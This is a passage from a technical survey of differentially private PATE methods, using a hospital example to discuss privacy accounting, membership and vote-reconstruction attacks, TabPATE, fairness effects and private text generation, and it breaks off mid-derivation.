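The published threshold can leak information about patients, much as the published ε can. If a threshold of 200 works best with a patient's record and 190 works best without it, the published threshold reveals whether the record was in the data. The hospital can bound this leak by including the privacy loss from every setting it tries. If it runs the whole procedure with 20 settings, each of which would give ε = 1.1 alone, the total is ε = 5.3. This is an upper bound, since it would cover publishing all 20 sets of labels, not only the best one.

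Choosing the settings without private data uses less of the privacy budget. For the smooth sensitivity step, Papernot and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that the δ term makes up half of the target ε, β equal to 0.4/λ, and σ_SS between two and four times √((λ + 1)/ε). For a target of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, these rules give λ = 24, β = 0.017 and σ_SS between 10 and 20, and publishing the total then adds between 0.11 and 0.30 to ε.

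T and the two vote noises are harder to set by rule, but a hospital can use a language model to invent patient records, build a practice ensemble from them, run it on the same public inputs, and tune the settings on its votes. The settings may be somewhat worse because the practice votes will not match the real ones exactly, but tuning this way adds no privacy loss.

### People with several records

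If the hospital randomly divides its records among 250 teachers, a patient's five admissions go to five different teachers about 96% of the time. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) shows that when u teachers have learned from the same record, each answer adds a privacy loss of up to u²λ/σ², because all u votes can move from one label to another together. The derivation relies only on a limit on how many votes can move, so it also applies to a patient whose five different records reach five teachers.

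For this patient, 1,000 answers at σ = 40 have a worst-case ε of 42 instead of 6.0. If every vote is 240 to 10, the data-dependent ε is about 2.5 instead of 0.50. The stated figures of 6.0 and 0.50 are correct for a single admission but of little use to this patient.

Keeping all of a patient's admissions in one share avoids this, but if each prompt holds only one record, the hospital then has to drop four of the five admissions or write a longer prompt. PromptPATE drew its examples at random from public benchmarks, so its ε applies to a single film review, and a critic who wrote several of them has less protection.

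Mühl and colleagues deliberately use the same formula to give people different levels of protection. In one MNIST experiment, they assigned a budget of ε = 1 to 34% of the records, 2 to 43% and 3 to 23%. Ordinary PATE has to apply the strictest budget to everyone and produced 365 labels. Copying the less protected records to more teachers produced 1,333 labels, and giving more weight to the votes of teachers with less protected records produced 1,312. The labels were about 97% accurate each time. They recommend that people choose between levels such as "high" and "low", and that a regulator or ethics committee set the numbers. A publisher who does this should report each group's ε, since a single number would be wrong for most patients.

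### What refusals and repeated questions reveal

The stated ε covers refusals as well as labels, as long as the hospital counts every test toward it. But a refusal is also evidence that the teachers disagreed about the input. This evidence is weak at the hospital's settings (T = 200 and σ1 = 150), where the test refuses 39% of inputs with a vote of 240 to 10 and 66% of those with a vote of 140 to 110. With PromptPATE's one-vote noise, a refusal makes it almost certain that the leading label had at most 182 of the 200 votes.

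Disagreement among the teachers can reveal sensitive information if the input describes a real person. Wang tested this in 2022 on the Adult census data, where about 1% of people have a PhD. Wang removed the columns on education and trained 250 random forests as teachers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The attacker guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed on the prediction. On a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and others, 75% of these guesses were right, probably because each teacher had seen very few PhD holders and had learned different accidental patterns from them.

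The same attack would be much less precise on the real population. A precision of 75% on a balanced set means that the rule flags PhD holders at three times the rate of other people. If 1% of the population holds a PhD, a flag therefore raises the attacker's belief that someone has one from 1% to about 2.9%. This is still informative, and an attacker could combine it with other signals.

The attacker does not need to see the votes. Wang's attack reconstructs them from the released labels in three steps:

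- The attacker sends the same input many times and records how often each label wins.
- The attacker uses a formula for the chance that each label wins, given the vote counts and σ, and adjusts the guessed counts by gradient descent until the formula matches the recorded frequencies.
- The formula depends only on the differences between counts, so the attacker shifts all of them by the same amount until they add up to the number of teachers.

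Suppose 240 of the hospital's teachers vote for one label and 10 for the other. With σ = 40, the losing label wins about once in 42,000 tries, so an attacker who repeats the query 1,000 times learns only that the majority is large. With σ = 100, the losing label wins about 5% of the time, and 1,000 repetitions are enough to estimate the gap to within about 9 votes. More noise therefore helps the attacker, up to a point. With no noise, the attacker would learn only the winner, and at σ = 400 the errors in the experiment had started to rise again.

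Wang ran the attack on real votes from the MNIST and SVHN ensembles, with 15 inputs from each. The first runs used σ = 40 and stopped when the accounting reached the ε of the 2018 paper (1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN). On average, the attack miscounted 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. With 10,000 queries per input, the error was often as low as 3%, and the attack's ε was between about 1 and 12. Raising σ often lowered both the error and the ε.

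None of this breaks the differential privacy guarantee, which protects the teachers' training records. The query describes the person with the PhD, and removing any one training record would hardly change the teachers' vote on that query. The attacker learns the ensemble's prediction about that person, and no value of ε prevents this kind of inference.

Publishing one label per input defeats the attack, because nobody can estimate frequencies from a single draw. The inputs also come from a public collection, so there is usually no patient to expose. But fifty near-copies of the same case description in the pool would help an attacker almost as much as fifty labels for one input, so the hospital should remove near-duplicates first. If it lets other hospitals submit their own patients' cases for labelling, it is running the kind of service that Wang attacked.

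For such a service, Wang considers several defences and finds all of them weak:

- **A smaller privacy budget.** The attack's error was only weakly related to its ε (a correlation of −0.20), so a strict budget does not reliably stop it.
- **A limit on the number of queries.** The attack needs no more queries than an honest client uses to train a student.
- **Returning the same answer to a repeated query.** This would work in theory, but the attacker can change the input slightly each time. It is also impossible where the queries are encrypted or no central party sees them.
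- **Grouping similar queries and limiting each group.** In the 2024 thesis, Wang expects attackers to respond with inputs that look very different but get the same treatment from the model. Nobody had tested this defence or the way around it.
- **Teachers that work equally well for every group.** Disagreement would then reveal less about who belongs to a minority, but there is no dependable way to train such teachers.

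The third defence is even weaker when the teachers are language models, because anyone can paraphrase a case description in hundreds of ways without changing its meaning.

### Attacks on privately adapted language models

Researchers also check stated ε values by attacking the finished model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this for models adapted with DP-SGD in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They adapted Pythia 1B, a language model with public training data, in four ways: fine-tuning all the weights, fine-tuning only the last layer, training LoRA adapters, and training a prefix (learned vectors that act like a prompt). Some of the private data resembled Pythia's pretraining data (books, code and emails), and some did not (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia).

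The table shows the average AUC of a strong membership inference attack, in which the attacker trains a second model in the same way on other data from the same source, for comparison. The last row gives the highest AUC that the stated ε allows, ignoring δ.

| Adaptation | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 8 | Unlike pretraining data, ε = 0.1 | Like pretraining data, ε = 8 | Like pretraining data, ε = 0.1 |
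|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Highest possible | 0.9997 | 0.525 | 0.9997 | 0.525 |

At ε = 0.1, nearly all the results are above the limit, which should be impossible. Either the training did not achieve the stated ε, or the attack distinguished members from non-members using something other than the effect of training, such as a difference between the two groups of texts. The same problem may have inflated the results at ε = 8 too. A simpler attack that used the public Pythia model for comparison had average AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51 at ε = 0.1 and 0.50 to 0.58 at ε = 8.

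The results at ε = 8 suggest that real attacks do not always fall far short of what the proof allows. On chat dialogues, the strong attack reached an AUC of 0.98 against a model with a fine-tuned last layer. Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk and that sensitive data need a much smaller ε.

These AUCs do not apply to labels released with PATE. The attack uses the probability that a model gives to a private text after training on it, and a PATE student is not trained on the private texts. Chadha and colleagues' audit of a rebuilt PromptPATE is more direct evidence, since its attacker queried the teachers for labels.

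The finding that matters more for PATE is that private data from the same source as the pretraining data leaked about as much as data the model had seen in pretraining. Marek and colleagues therefore propose auditing both stages together, with an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in the pretraining data, the adaptation data, both or neither.

When PATE's teachers share a base model, a record in that model's pretraining data can influence every teacher. If the record is also in the private dataset, the limit of one vote per record applies only to the private copy, and ε doesn't cover the pretraining copy. A hospital's internal records are unlikely to have been in a pretraining set, but film reviews, emails and forum posts may well have been. For those that were, the stated ε covers only the smaller part of the exposure.

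## Which inputs get labelled

PATE limits what the labels reveal, but the hospital publishes the inputs word for word, so it needs case descriptions that it is free to publish. It could collect public text that resembles its own records, use less similar public text, or generate the descriptions. The choice affects how accurate the labels are, how often the teachers agree, and which kinds of patient appear in the dataset.

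### Public text

In most PATE experiments, the public inputs resemble the private records because researchers set aside part of one benchmark and treat it as public. The hospital's equivalent would be its own patients' notes, which it cannot publish. It could ask some patients for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, give medicine as an example of a field where PATE cannot work if nobody has released patient notes.

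Public text is easier to find when it doesn't have to resemble the private data. Duan and colleagues tested the effect of using dissimilar text by running PromptPATE twice on each task, once with inputs from the same dataset as the private examples and once with inputs from another source. The table gives the student's accuracy (in per cent) with GPT-3 Babbage.

| Private task | Zero-shot | Inputs from the same dataset | Inputs from elsewhere | Source of the other inputs |
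|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 87.2 | imdb, another set of film reviews |
| agnews | 62.0 | 71.7 | 67.9 | arisetv, another news source |
| trec | 40.7 | 52.8 | 50.9 | qqp, a set of paired questions |
| dbpedia | 44.2 | 80.3 | 74.6 | agnews |

The loss was larger than the spread between runs only on agnews and dbpedia. On agnews it was almost the same (3.9 points) when each teacher had four examples instead of one. The reported ε rose by 4% to 5%, so the teachers seem to have agreed nearly as often on unfamiliar inputs.

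These results probably overstate how well such inputs would serve the hospital. A PromptPATE student is a single labelled example, which mainly has to show the model the task and the label names. A news report about an election has no correct label among dbpedia's 14 categories, but if most teachers label it "politician", the pair still shows the model what an answer looks like. A dataset for training other models, however, has to cover the whole task, and news articles would yield hardly any examples of dbpedia's categories for plants or villages, however many the teachers labelled. Published case reports would give the hospital a similar problem, because journals favour unusual patients.

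### TabPATE

Wahdany and colleagues designed TabPATE to work on tables without any public inputs. Its teachers all use TabPFN, a frozen model that predicts a row's label from labelled rows in its context, much as a language model learns from examples in a prompt. TabPATE splits the private rows into disjoint shares and gives each teacher one as its context.

The inputs come from the table's list of features. For each feature, the publisher states the lowest and highest possible value, and the program draws a value either evenly from this range or from a bell curve centred on its midpoint. Drawing inputs this way uses no private data, so it adds nothing to ε. The ranges have to come from general knowledge, because if the hospital took the upper limit for age from its own records, it would reveal the age of its oldest patient.

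Rows made this way can be unrealistic, so TabPATE can use part of the privacy budget to make them more like the private ones. It scales down any private row whose feature vector is longer than a limit C, then adds Gaussian noise to three totals: the number of rows, the sum of each feature and the sum of each feature squared. One row can change these by at most 1, C and C² respectively. The noisy totals give an approximate mean and variance for each feature (the marginals), from which TabPATE draws new rows. This step uses αε and half of δ, where α is a parameter between 0 and 1, and leaves (1 − α)ε and the other half of δ for labelling.

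Confident-GNMax then labels the invented rows until the budget runs out. The student is the same frozen model, with the labelled rows as its context. Even with marginals, the features vary independently, so an invented patient may be twenty years old and have thirty previous admissions.

For the same relative precision, releasing marginals from a larger table gives a smaller privacy loss. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of its patients have each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as taking insulin. One patient can change all 20 counts by one. With noise of 500 on each count, about 1.5% of the 34,104 records, releasing the counts gives ε = 0.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same relative precision on a table of 748 rows would give ε = 2.0.

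Wahdany and colleagues tested TabPATE on five tables with two classes each, the smallest of which has 748 rows. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that always predicts the commoner class scores 50%. The averages were:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| PromptPATE, with 30% of the training rows as public inputs | 61.3% | 68.6% |
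| Noisy vote on every user's query, with no student | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| DP-SGD, on an ordinary neural network | 51.9% | 52.3% |

Without privacy protection, TabPFN reached 76.7%. The comparison with DP-SGD deserves little weight because two quite different methods (private synthetic data and private prototypes) have identical averages and standard deviations in the paper, which suggests a copying error.

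The averages for TabPATE also disagree with the paper's own results for each table. Those results at ε = 10 are below, and the last row is the mean of the five.

| Table | No privacy | PromptPATE | TabPATE, feature ranges | TabPATE, marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 65.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Credit-G | 67.2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Diabetes | 72.7 | 63.6 | 75.7 | 63.8 |
| Phoneme | 88.0 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
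| Wilt | 89.4 | 89.7 | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| Mean | 76.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 64.3 |

Neither version of TabPATE averages 71.2%, and picking the better version for each table gives only 69.6%. At ε = 1, the version with feature ranges averages 62.0% and PromptPATE averages 61.2%. The results for each table therefore reverse the reported ranking at both values of ε. They support the weaker conclusion that invented rows can do about as well as real ones on some tables and much worse on others.

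Drawing rows from the feature ranges works poorly on the Wilt table, where one of the two classes is very rare and few of the drawn rows fall near the real data. Drawing rows from the marginals instead fixed this, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points on the other four tables. A publisher would have to know in advance which version suits its table, because the privacy proof does not cover trying both on the private rows.

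Inventing rows from feature ranges also works less well as the number of features grows. If the real rows take up a third of each feature's range, about one invented row in 243 falls in the region they occupy with 5 features, and one in 3.5 billion with 20. In tests on four other tables at ε = 10, TabPATE with feature ranges scored 0.775 on Adult (census records), against 0.781 without privacy. On Madelon, which has 500 features, it scored only 0.529, against 0.907 without privacy. PromptPATE, which uses real inputs, scored 0.539 on Madelon, so the invented rows were not the only difficulty. Madelon has 2,600 rows, and each teacher received only a fraction of them.

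### Regression and attacks on TabPATE

TabPATE can also predict numbers, though less well. It rescales the target to between 0 and 1, averages the teachers' predictions and adds Gaussian noise. One record can change the average of K teachers by at most 1/K. The error measure is the typical error divided by the target's standard deviation, so always guessing the mean gives a score of about 1.

Across eight tables at ε = 10, the average error was 0.405 without privacy, 0.605 for PromptPATE with real inputs, 0.806 for TabPATE with feature ranges and 0.759 for TabPATE with marginals. On Ames Housing, a table of house prices, both versions of TabPATE had an error of about 0.95, so the student had learned almost nothing. One reason may be that averaging the teachers' answers produces no winning label, so every answer has the full privacy loss however closely the teachers agree. With 250 teachers,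 1,000 answers at ε = 4.1 would need noise equal to 16% of the target's range on each label.

Wahdany and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which rows the teachers had seen. The attacker builds 128 practice contexts, half of them containing the target row, records the model's confidence on that row with each, and checks which group the real model resembles. On Credit-G, a table of loan applicants, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.76 against the unprotected model and identified 10.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Against the TabPATE student, the attack did little better than guessing at both ε = 1 and ε = 10.

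This test provides limited evidence because the student had barely learned the task. Its balanced accuracy on Credit-G was at most 56.5%, so it had little information to leak. A test on Phoneme, where the student did much better than chance, would be more informative.

Tabular data also leaks when it is given to a language model as text. On the Credit-G dataset with no privacy protection, a version of Wen and colleagues' repeated-label attack reached an AUC of 0.88 against TabPFN and 0.73 to 0.74 against two language models.

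### Generated text

Text has no feature ranges to draw from, and labels for randomly drawn words would teach a student little. A language model can write plausible inputs instead, and these add nothing to ε if its prompt contains no private records. The hospital could keep part of TabPATE's method by drawing an age, a set of conditions and a length of stay from ranges or noisy totals, then asking a language model to write a matching case description. Wahdany and colleagues did not test this. The descriptions might be fluent but too uniform, since the model would tend to describe a typical patient.

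Starting from the private texts themselves would make the inputs more realistic. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, do this to produce synthetic text, in the following steps:

1. Pick private texts at random as seeds and mask identifying details such as phone numbers.
2. Have a summarising model write several more abstract versions of each seed.
3. Score how similar each version is to its seed, add Gaussian noise to the scores and keep the version with the highest noisy score.
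4. Have a language model write new texts from the chosen versions.
5. Delete the new texts that are closest to the seeds, and those that a small model trained on earlier outputs finds too predictable.

The comparison method was AUG-PE, which prompts a language model with a general description of the private texts and then selects the outputs that match them best. On Reddit posts about financial hardship, with GPT-4o-mini as the writer and no noise in either method, a small model trained on the seeded texts predicted the next word correctly 32.8% of the time, against 19.9% for one trained on AUG-PE's texts. When both methods had a limited ε, AUG-PE was more accurate with GPT-4o-mini. Three membership inference attacks on the seeded texts had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.59.

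Differential privacy covers only step 3 of this method, the choice among versions. All the versions are summaries of the same private post, and the noise does not affect them, so even a random choice publishes something derived from that post. The choice is close to random, since at ε = 1 the method's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 on scores that run from 0 to 1. This may explain why accuracy with smaller models hardly changed between ε = 4 and ε = 1. Ma and Rajtmajer also warn that an attacker could combine many synthetic texts to rebuild one person's profile.

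Private seeds are therefore unsuitable for generating PATE's inputs. The hospital would publish paraphrases of its patients' notes alongside the labels, and the labels' small ε would not cover the paraphrases. A prompt that only describes the kind of text needed is safer. The resulting text is less realistic, but this matters less for PATE than for most uses of synthetic text because the private information is in the labels. AUG-PE's selection step is the closest equivalent of TabPATE's marginals, and it also uses some of the privacy budget.

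### What the filter leaves out

Confident-GNMax labels an input only when enough teachers agree, so some inputs never reach the published dataset, whatever their source. Teachers tend to disagree about ambiguous inputs and about kinds of input that appear in few teachers' training data. On Glyph, a dataset of printed characters, Papernot and colleagues expected that a student would need more queries to get labels for the rarer characters. They also expected weak agreement among teachers on mislabelled images, which are outliers.

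The low refusal rate on Glyph probably understates the effect on messy data. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded characters with very few images, some at least 50 times rarer than the most common character, and merged characters that people could not tell apart. This removed many of the inputs most likely to fail the test.

How much the filter skews the dataset depends on the noise in its test. The hospital's noisy test removes only some of the inputs with close votes. PromptPATE's nearly exact test on film reviews would remove almost every input in a group on which the teachers usually split 170 to 30, although 85% of the teachers agree.

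With prompted teachers, a rare group can also pass the filter because the teachers share a base model. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's patients have a certain condition. About 75% of teachers with 136 records each would have seen at least one such patient, but only 4% of teachers with four records in a prompt would have. The other 96% would rely on the base model's existing predictions, and they may well agree. The published dataset would then include the group with labels that depend very little on the hospital's records.

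### Unequal accuracy

Private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others even without a filter. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a sentiment classifier for tweets, trained with DP-SGD, that lost more accuracy on African-American users than on the majority group.

Uniyal and colleagues compared DP-SGD with PATE on handwritten digits, after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,000 to 500. With 50 teachers, PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on 8s at the same ε. They suggest this is because PATE's teachers train without noise, while DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, which obscures the small contribution of a rare class. On photographs of house numbers, where they only halved the number of 8s, both methods scored below 5% on that digit.

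Accuracy on the digit 8 was best with 10 teachers and close to zero with 250, when each teacher had about two images of an 8 and twenty of every other digit. More teachers reduce the privacy loss, as the hospital's calculations showed, but most of the resulting loss in accuracy falls on patients in small groups.

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, analyse the effect of the voting noise. They compare a student trained on the noisy labels with one trained on the noiseless vote, and measure how much extra error the noise causes for each group. For a student that uses logistic regression, the expected distance between the two students' parameters is at most

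$$\frac{1}{m\kappa}\sum_{x}p_x\,\lVert x\rVert ,$$

where m is the number of public inputs, κ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, p_x is the chance that noise changes the winning label for input x, and ‖x‖ is the length of its feature vector. The inputs that distort the student most are therefore those with close votes or large feature values. A group with many such inputs can lose more accuracy even if it is as large as the others. In their experiments on credit data, larger ensembles narrowed the gap between groups.

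This measure leaves out mistakes that the teachers share. If all the teachers are wrong about elderly patients, both students learn the same error, and the noise appears harmless. Uniyal and colleagues' test accuracies include such mistakes, which may be why their results for large ensembles look so much worse.

As a remedy, Tran and Fioretto propose soft labels, which are each label's noisy share of the votes. For a vote of 140 to 110 with σ = 40, the student would receive shares of 0.56 and 0.44, each with noise of standard deviation 0.16, instead of a single label that differs from the majority's 30% of the time. On credit data and photographs of faces, this reduced the gap between groups without reducing accuracy. They say that the privacy loss is the same as for ordinary PATE, which is true of the worst-case formula. But ordinary PATE has a lower privacy loss when the majority is clear,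 and soft labels do not, so 1,000 votes of 240 to 10 would give the hospital a privacy loss of ε = 6.0 instead of 0.50.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), a different paper from the one by Uniyal and colleagues with the same main title, trained generators on digits with unequal class sizes. The disparities between classes were much smaller with PATE than with DP-SGD. But as privacy became stricter, PATE made the class sizes in the generated data more unequal, while DP-SGD evened them out.

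### Whether the missing labels are worth having

Papernot and colleagues answer the worry about refused inputs well, arguing that contested labels are often wrong anyway. This seems right for mislabelled or truly ambiguous inputs, and it fits their finding that students usually did better with filtered labels.

The reply is weaker for rare but clear cases, such as patients with an uncommon condition that a specialist would easily recognise. Their labels could be correct if enough teachers had seen similar patients. Papernot and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which barely changes if a student fails on 1% of cases. The filter also conflicts with the usual approach in active learning, where a model asks for labels on inputs it is unsure about, because those labels show where the boundary between classes lies. Confident-GNMax keeps mostly inputs far from the boundary.

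No experiment in this literature isolates the filter's effect on each group. Tran and Fioretto analyse voting without a threshold and mention only at the end that leaving out low-agreement inputs may bias the sample.

The hospital can at least measure this bias in its own dataset. The privacy accounting already covers the refusals, and the inputs are public, so comparing refusal rates for different kinds of patient adds nothing to ε. If the rate is higher for patients over 80, the hospital can submit more case descriptions of such patients. To get as many labels from votes of 140 to 110 as from votes of 240 to 10, it would need to submit 1.8 times as many inputs, and noise would still reverse 30% of the labels from the closer votes. It may do better to publish the refused descriptions without labels, so that other hospitals can see which cases are missing and have their own doctors label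 them.

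## From class labels to generated text

In ordinary PATE, the teachers can only choose one label from a short list for each case description. If they could generate text together, the hospital could release a sentence of discharge advice for every case, or use the teachers to generate the case descriptions as well. A language model generates one token at a time, so the direct extension of PATE treats every token as a query. Each teacher votes for the next token given the text so far, the noisy vote selects one, and every teacher adds that token to the text before the next vote.

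The length of generated text alone greatly increases the privacy loss. With 250 teachers, σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, releasing a thousand labels has a worst-case ε of 6.0. A thousand sentences of 50 tokens take 50,000 queries, which raises ε to 69. More teachers solve much of this problem because they allow more noise. With its 8,526 prompts as teachers and σ = 500, the hospital could release the same sentences at ε = 3.2.

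### Why the votes split

The number of options is harder to deal with. The older GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and Llama-3 among about 128,000. GNMax adds noise to every token's vote count. With 50,000 draws at σ = 500, the largest is typically about 2,100 votes, so some token that no teacher chose appears to have the votes of a quarter of the ensemble.

A clear majority would still beat that token, but text often has no majority. A case description can open with "The", "A", "This" or the patient's age, and none of these is wrong. If r tokens are equally good and each of n teachers samples one, each token gets about n/r votes. With ten good openings and the hospital's 8,526 teachers, each opening would get about 853 votes, and a token that no teacher chose would win about nine times out of ten. If the aggregator required 60% of the teachers to agree, it would never release a token. Sampling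 the votes again would not help, because each count varies by only about 28 votes between attempts.

Even when the vote works, it distorts the text by favouring the most likely wording. Suppose the teachers give one wording a probability of 60% and another 30%. At σ = 500 the second wording wins about once in 6,000 queries, although a language model would normally use it three times in ten. This is harmless for a class label, since only one label is right. But a publisher who wants a thousand realistic case descriptions needs the full range of wordings, and ordinary voting would return nearly the same description every time.

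### Averaging probabilities

Tian, Zhao and colleagues, in *SeqPATE* (2022), dealt with the length of generated text by having the teachers predict single words instead of generating whole texts. GPT-2 first completes public sentence openings into full sentences. The teachers, models fine-tuned on disjoint shares of the private text, then predict the next word at positions in these public sentences. The student learns from both the sentences and the teachers' predictions.

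SeqPATE avoids splitting votes by averaging the teachers' full probability distributions, and it adds Gaussian noise to every probability. One record changes one teacher's distribution, and the squared changes to the summed probabilities add up to at most 2, the same as when one vote moves. SeqPATE also keeps only the student's most likely tokens, which together hold 95% of the student's probability. This adds no privacy loss because the student was trained only on public or released data. The teachers are queried only at positions where the student gives a low rank to the actual next word.

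The test measured quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better. It used 2,000 teachers, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. On flight-booking dialogues the student scored 8.0, compared with 3.9 for a model trained on the private text without protection and 19.4 for one trained only on the public sentences. On sentences from the European Parliament, the corresponding scores were 33.9, 23.3 and 45.4.

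When Tian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a vote, perplexity rose to 12.0 on the dialogues and 39.2 on the parliamentary text, which is consistent with teachers splitting their votes among tokens. They also varied the number of tokens kept, and perplexity on the dialogues was 18.2 with one token, 7.9 with 50 and 9.2 with 200. Keeping too few tokens discards information from the teachers, while keeping too many adds noise.

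SeqPATE also gives all of a user's dialogues to the same teacher where it can, which was possible for 96.6% of users. The hospital could do the same with a patient's admissions. SeqPATE shares a weakness with soft labels, which is that its privacy loss doesn't fall when the teachers agree.

### Writing four examples

A hospital that only wants a prompt needs far less text. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*, Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023) used the ensemble to generate just four examples. A model can use these examples in its prompt to answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

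For each token, the program draws a fresh random set of private records with the required label and divides them among many prompts. The model gives next-token probabilities for each prompt, and the program combines them, adds noise and picks the token with the highest result. Drawing fresh records each time reduces the privacy loss, because any given record is absent from most draws. The program considers only the tokens that the same model ranks as most likely when its prompt contains the instruction and the text so far but no private records.

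The table gives accuracy (in per cent) with GPT-3 Babbage. In the last two tasks, the model extracts a film's genre or director from a sentence. For the second column, the model generated its four examples from an instruction alone, without private data.

| Task | No examples | Invented examples | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agnews | 47.9 | 68.0 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
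| dbpedia | 30.4 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| trec | 35.4 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| Film genre | 17.2 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Film director | 47.9 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 80.1 |

The column of examples invented by the model is close to the control that PromptPATE lacked. The private examples at ε = 1 clearly improve on the invented ones only on dbpedia, although they seem to help enormously compared with no examples. On agnews they did slightly worse than the invented ones, and on the other three tasks the gain is close to the variation between runs or smaller. The model mostly needed a demonstration of the format, which it could supply itself.

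The privacy figures are also a little generous. For agnews, the four examples have ε = 1 at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁴, but ε = 1.9 at a δ ten times smaller.

### Counting keywords

Another way to stop votes from splitting is to have every teacher write a complete answer and count something coarser than tokens. In PromptPATEGen, Hanke and colleagues' extension of PromptPATE to text generation, the teachers answer a public input, a noisy count selects words that many of the answers share, and a language model writes a new answer from those words. Public inputs and their released answers then form the student's prompt.

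Teachers who open their sentences differently can still agree on "insulin" and "follow-up", so it no longer matters if an answer has ten good openings. But each record now influences more counts. If an answer contains 20 distinct keywords, changing one record can lower 20 counts by one and raise 20 others by one, so the squared changes add up to 40, compared with 2 for a single vote. At the same σ, the privacy loss is 20 times that of one vote, which is still less than the loss from 50 separate votes for a 50-token sentence.

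Cohen and colleagues object that methods of this kind help only when the teachers' answers mean the same thing. If half the teachers recommend a change of diet and the other half a change of medicine, the votes on keywords split just as the votes on tokens did. The publisher also needs separate tools to turn sentences into keywords and back.

### Using the randomness of sampling

Four examples are too few to train a model. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) produced thousands of examples by using the fact that a language model's ordinary random choice of the next token can already provide differential privacy.

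A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). The temperature τ controls how even these probabilities are. The method runs the model on a batch of about 250 prompts, each containing one private record, and limits every score to between −c and c. It then averages each token's scores across the batch and samples a token using the averages.

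With c = 10, adding or removing one record moves an average score by at most 10/250 = 0.04. At τ = 2, this changes the probability of any token by a factor of at most about 1.04, so a reader can infer little about the record from the published token. Tang and colleagues' method protects the whole distribution even though it publishes only one token from it. Amin and colleagues estimate that matching their own privacy level by protecting the whole distribution would require adding noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2 to the probabilities. With that much noise, a 30-token passage would have less than a 1% chance of containing no wrong tokens.

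Each example is generated entirely from one batch of records. A record affects only the text generated from its own batch, so the ε for the whole dataset is the same as the ε for one batch. Their formula allows about 120 private tokens per batch at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The hospital's 34,104 records would make 136 batches and yield about 16,000 tokens, enough for about 330 case descriptions of 50 tokens each.

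Not every token has to count towards that limit. At each step the program also runs a public prompt, which contains no private record, and compares its probabilities with the batch's average. If a noisy test finds them close, the program samples the token from the public prompt's probabilities instead, and the sparse vector technique means that token doesn't count. This narrowing adapts to the text, whereas a fixed list of likely tokens can exclude terms that are common in the hospital's records but rare elsewhere.

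The free tokens helped most on structured data. The test dataset was American film records in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names that any model can predict. At ε = 1 and τ = 2, the method produced 94 records without free tokens, 81% of them well-formed. With free tokens it produced 893, 96% of them well-formed. As few as 20% of the tokens in such data need the private records.

For ordinary text at ε = 1, GPT-3 (babbage-002) reached 78.7% accuracy on agnews with 64 synthetic examples in its prompt, compared with 84.7% with 64 real examples, 75.3% with four real ones and 24.8% with none. Amin and colleagues also generated datasets for fine-tuning a small classifier, ranging from 2,500 film reviews at ε = 1 to 200,000 business reviews at ε = 10.

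A higher temperature adds randomness, which gives more privacy but also makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. At τ = 2.5 without free tokens, only 5% of the film records were well-formed.

### Hot PATE

All these methods let teachers with several good options disagree, and then average, filter or summarise the disagreement. Hot PATE (Cohen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead reduces the disagreement by having all the teachers sample with the same random numbers, because teachers with similar probabilities disagree mainly when each samples independently.

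For every token j in the vocabulary, the program draws one random number u_j from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and gives the same numbers to all the teachers. Teacher i, which assigns token j the probability p_j^(i), votes for

$$y_i=\arg\max_j \frac{p^{(i)}_j}{u_j}.$$

Suppose one teacher gives "admitted", "seen" and "treated" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing each probability by its random number gives 0.31, 0.75 and 0.22, so this teacher votes for "seen", which has the largest ratio. A second teacher with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 uses the same random numbers, gets 0.38, 0.63 and 0.17, and also votes for "seen". With new random numbers, both might vote for "admitted". Each teacher still chooses each token with exactly the probability it gave that token.

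The chance that teachers i and k cast the same vote is

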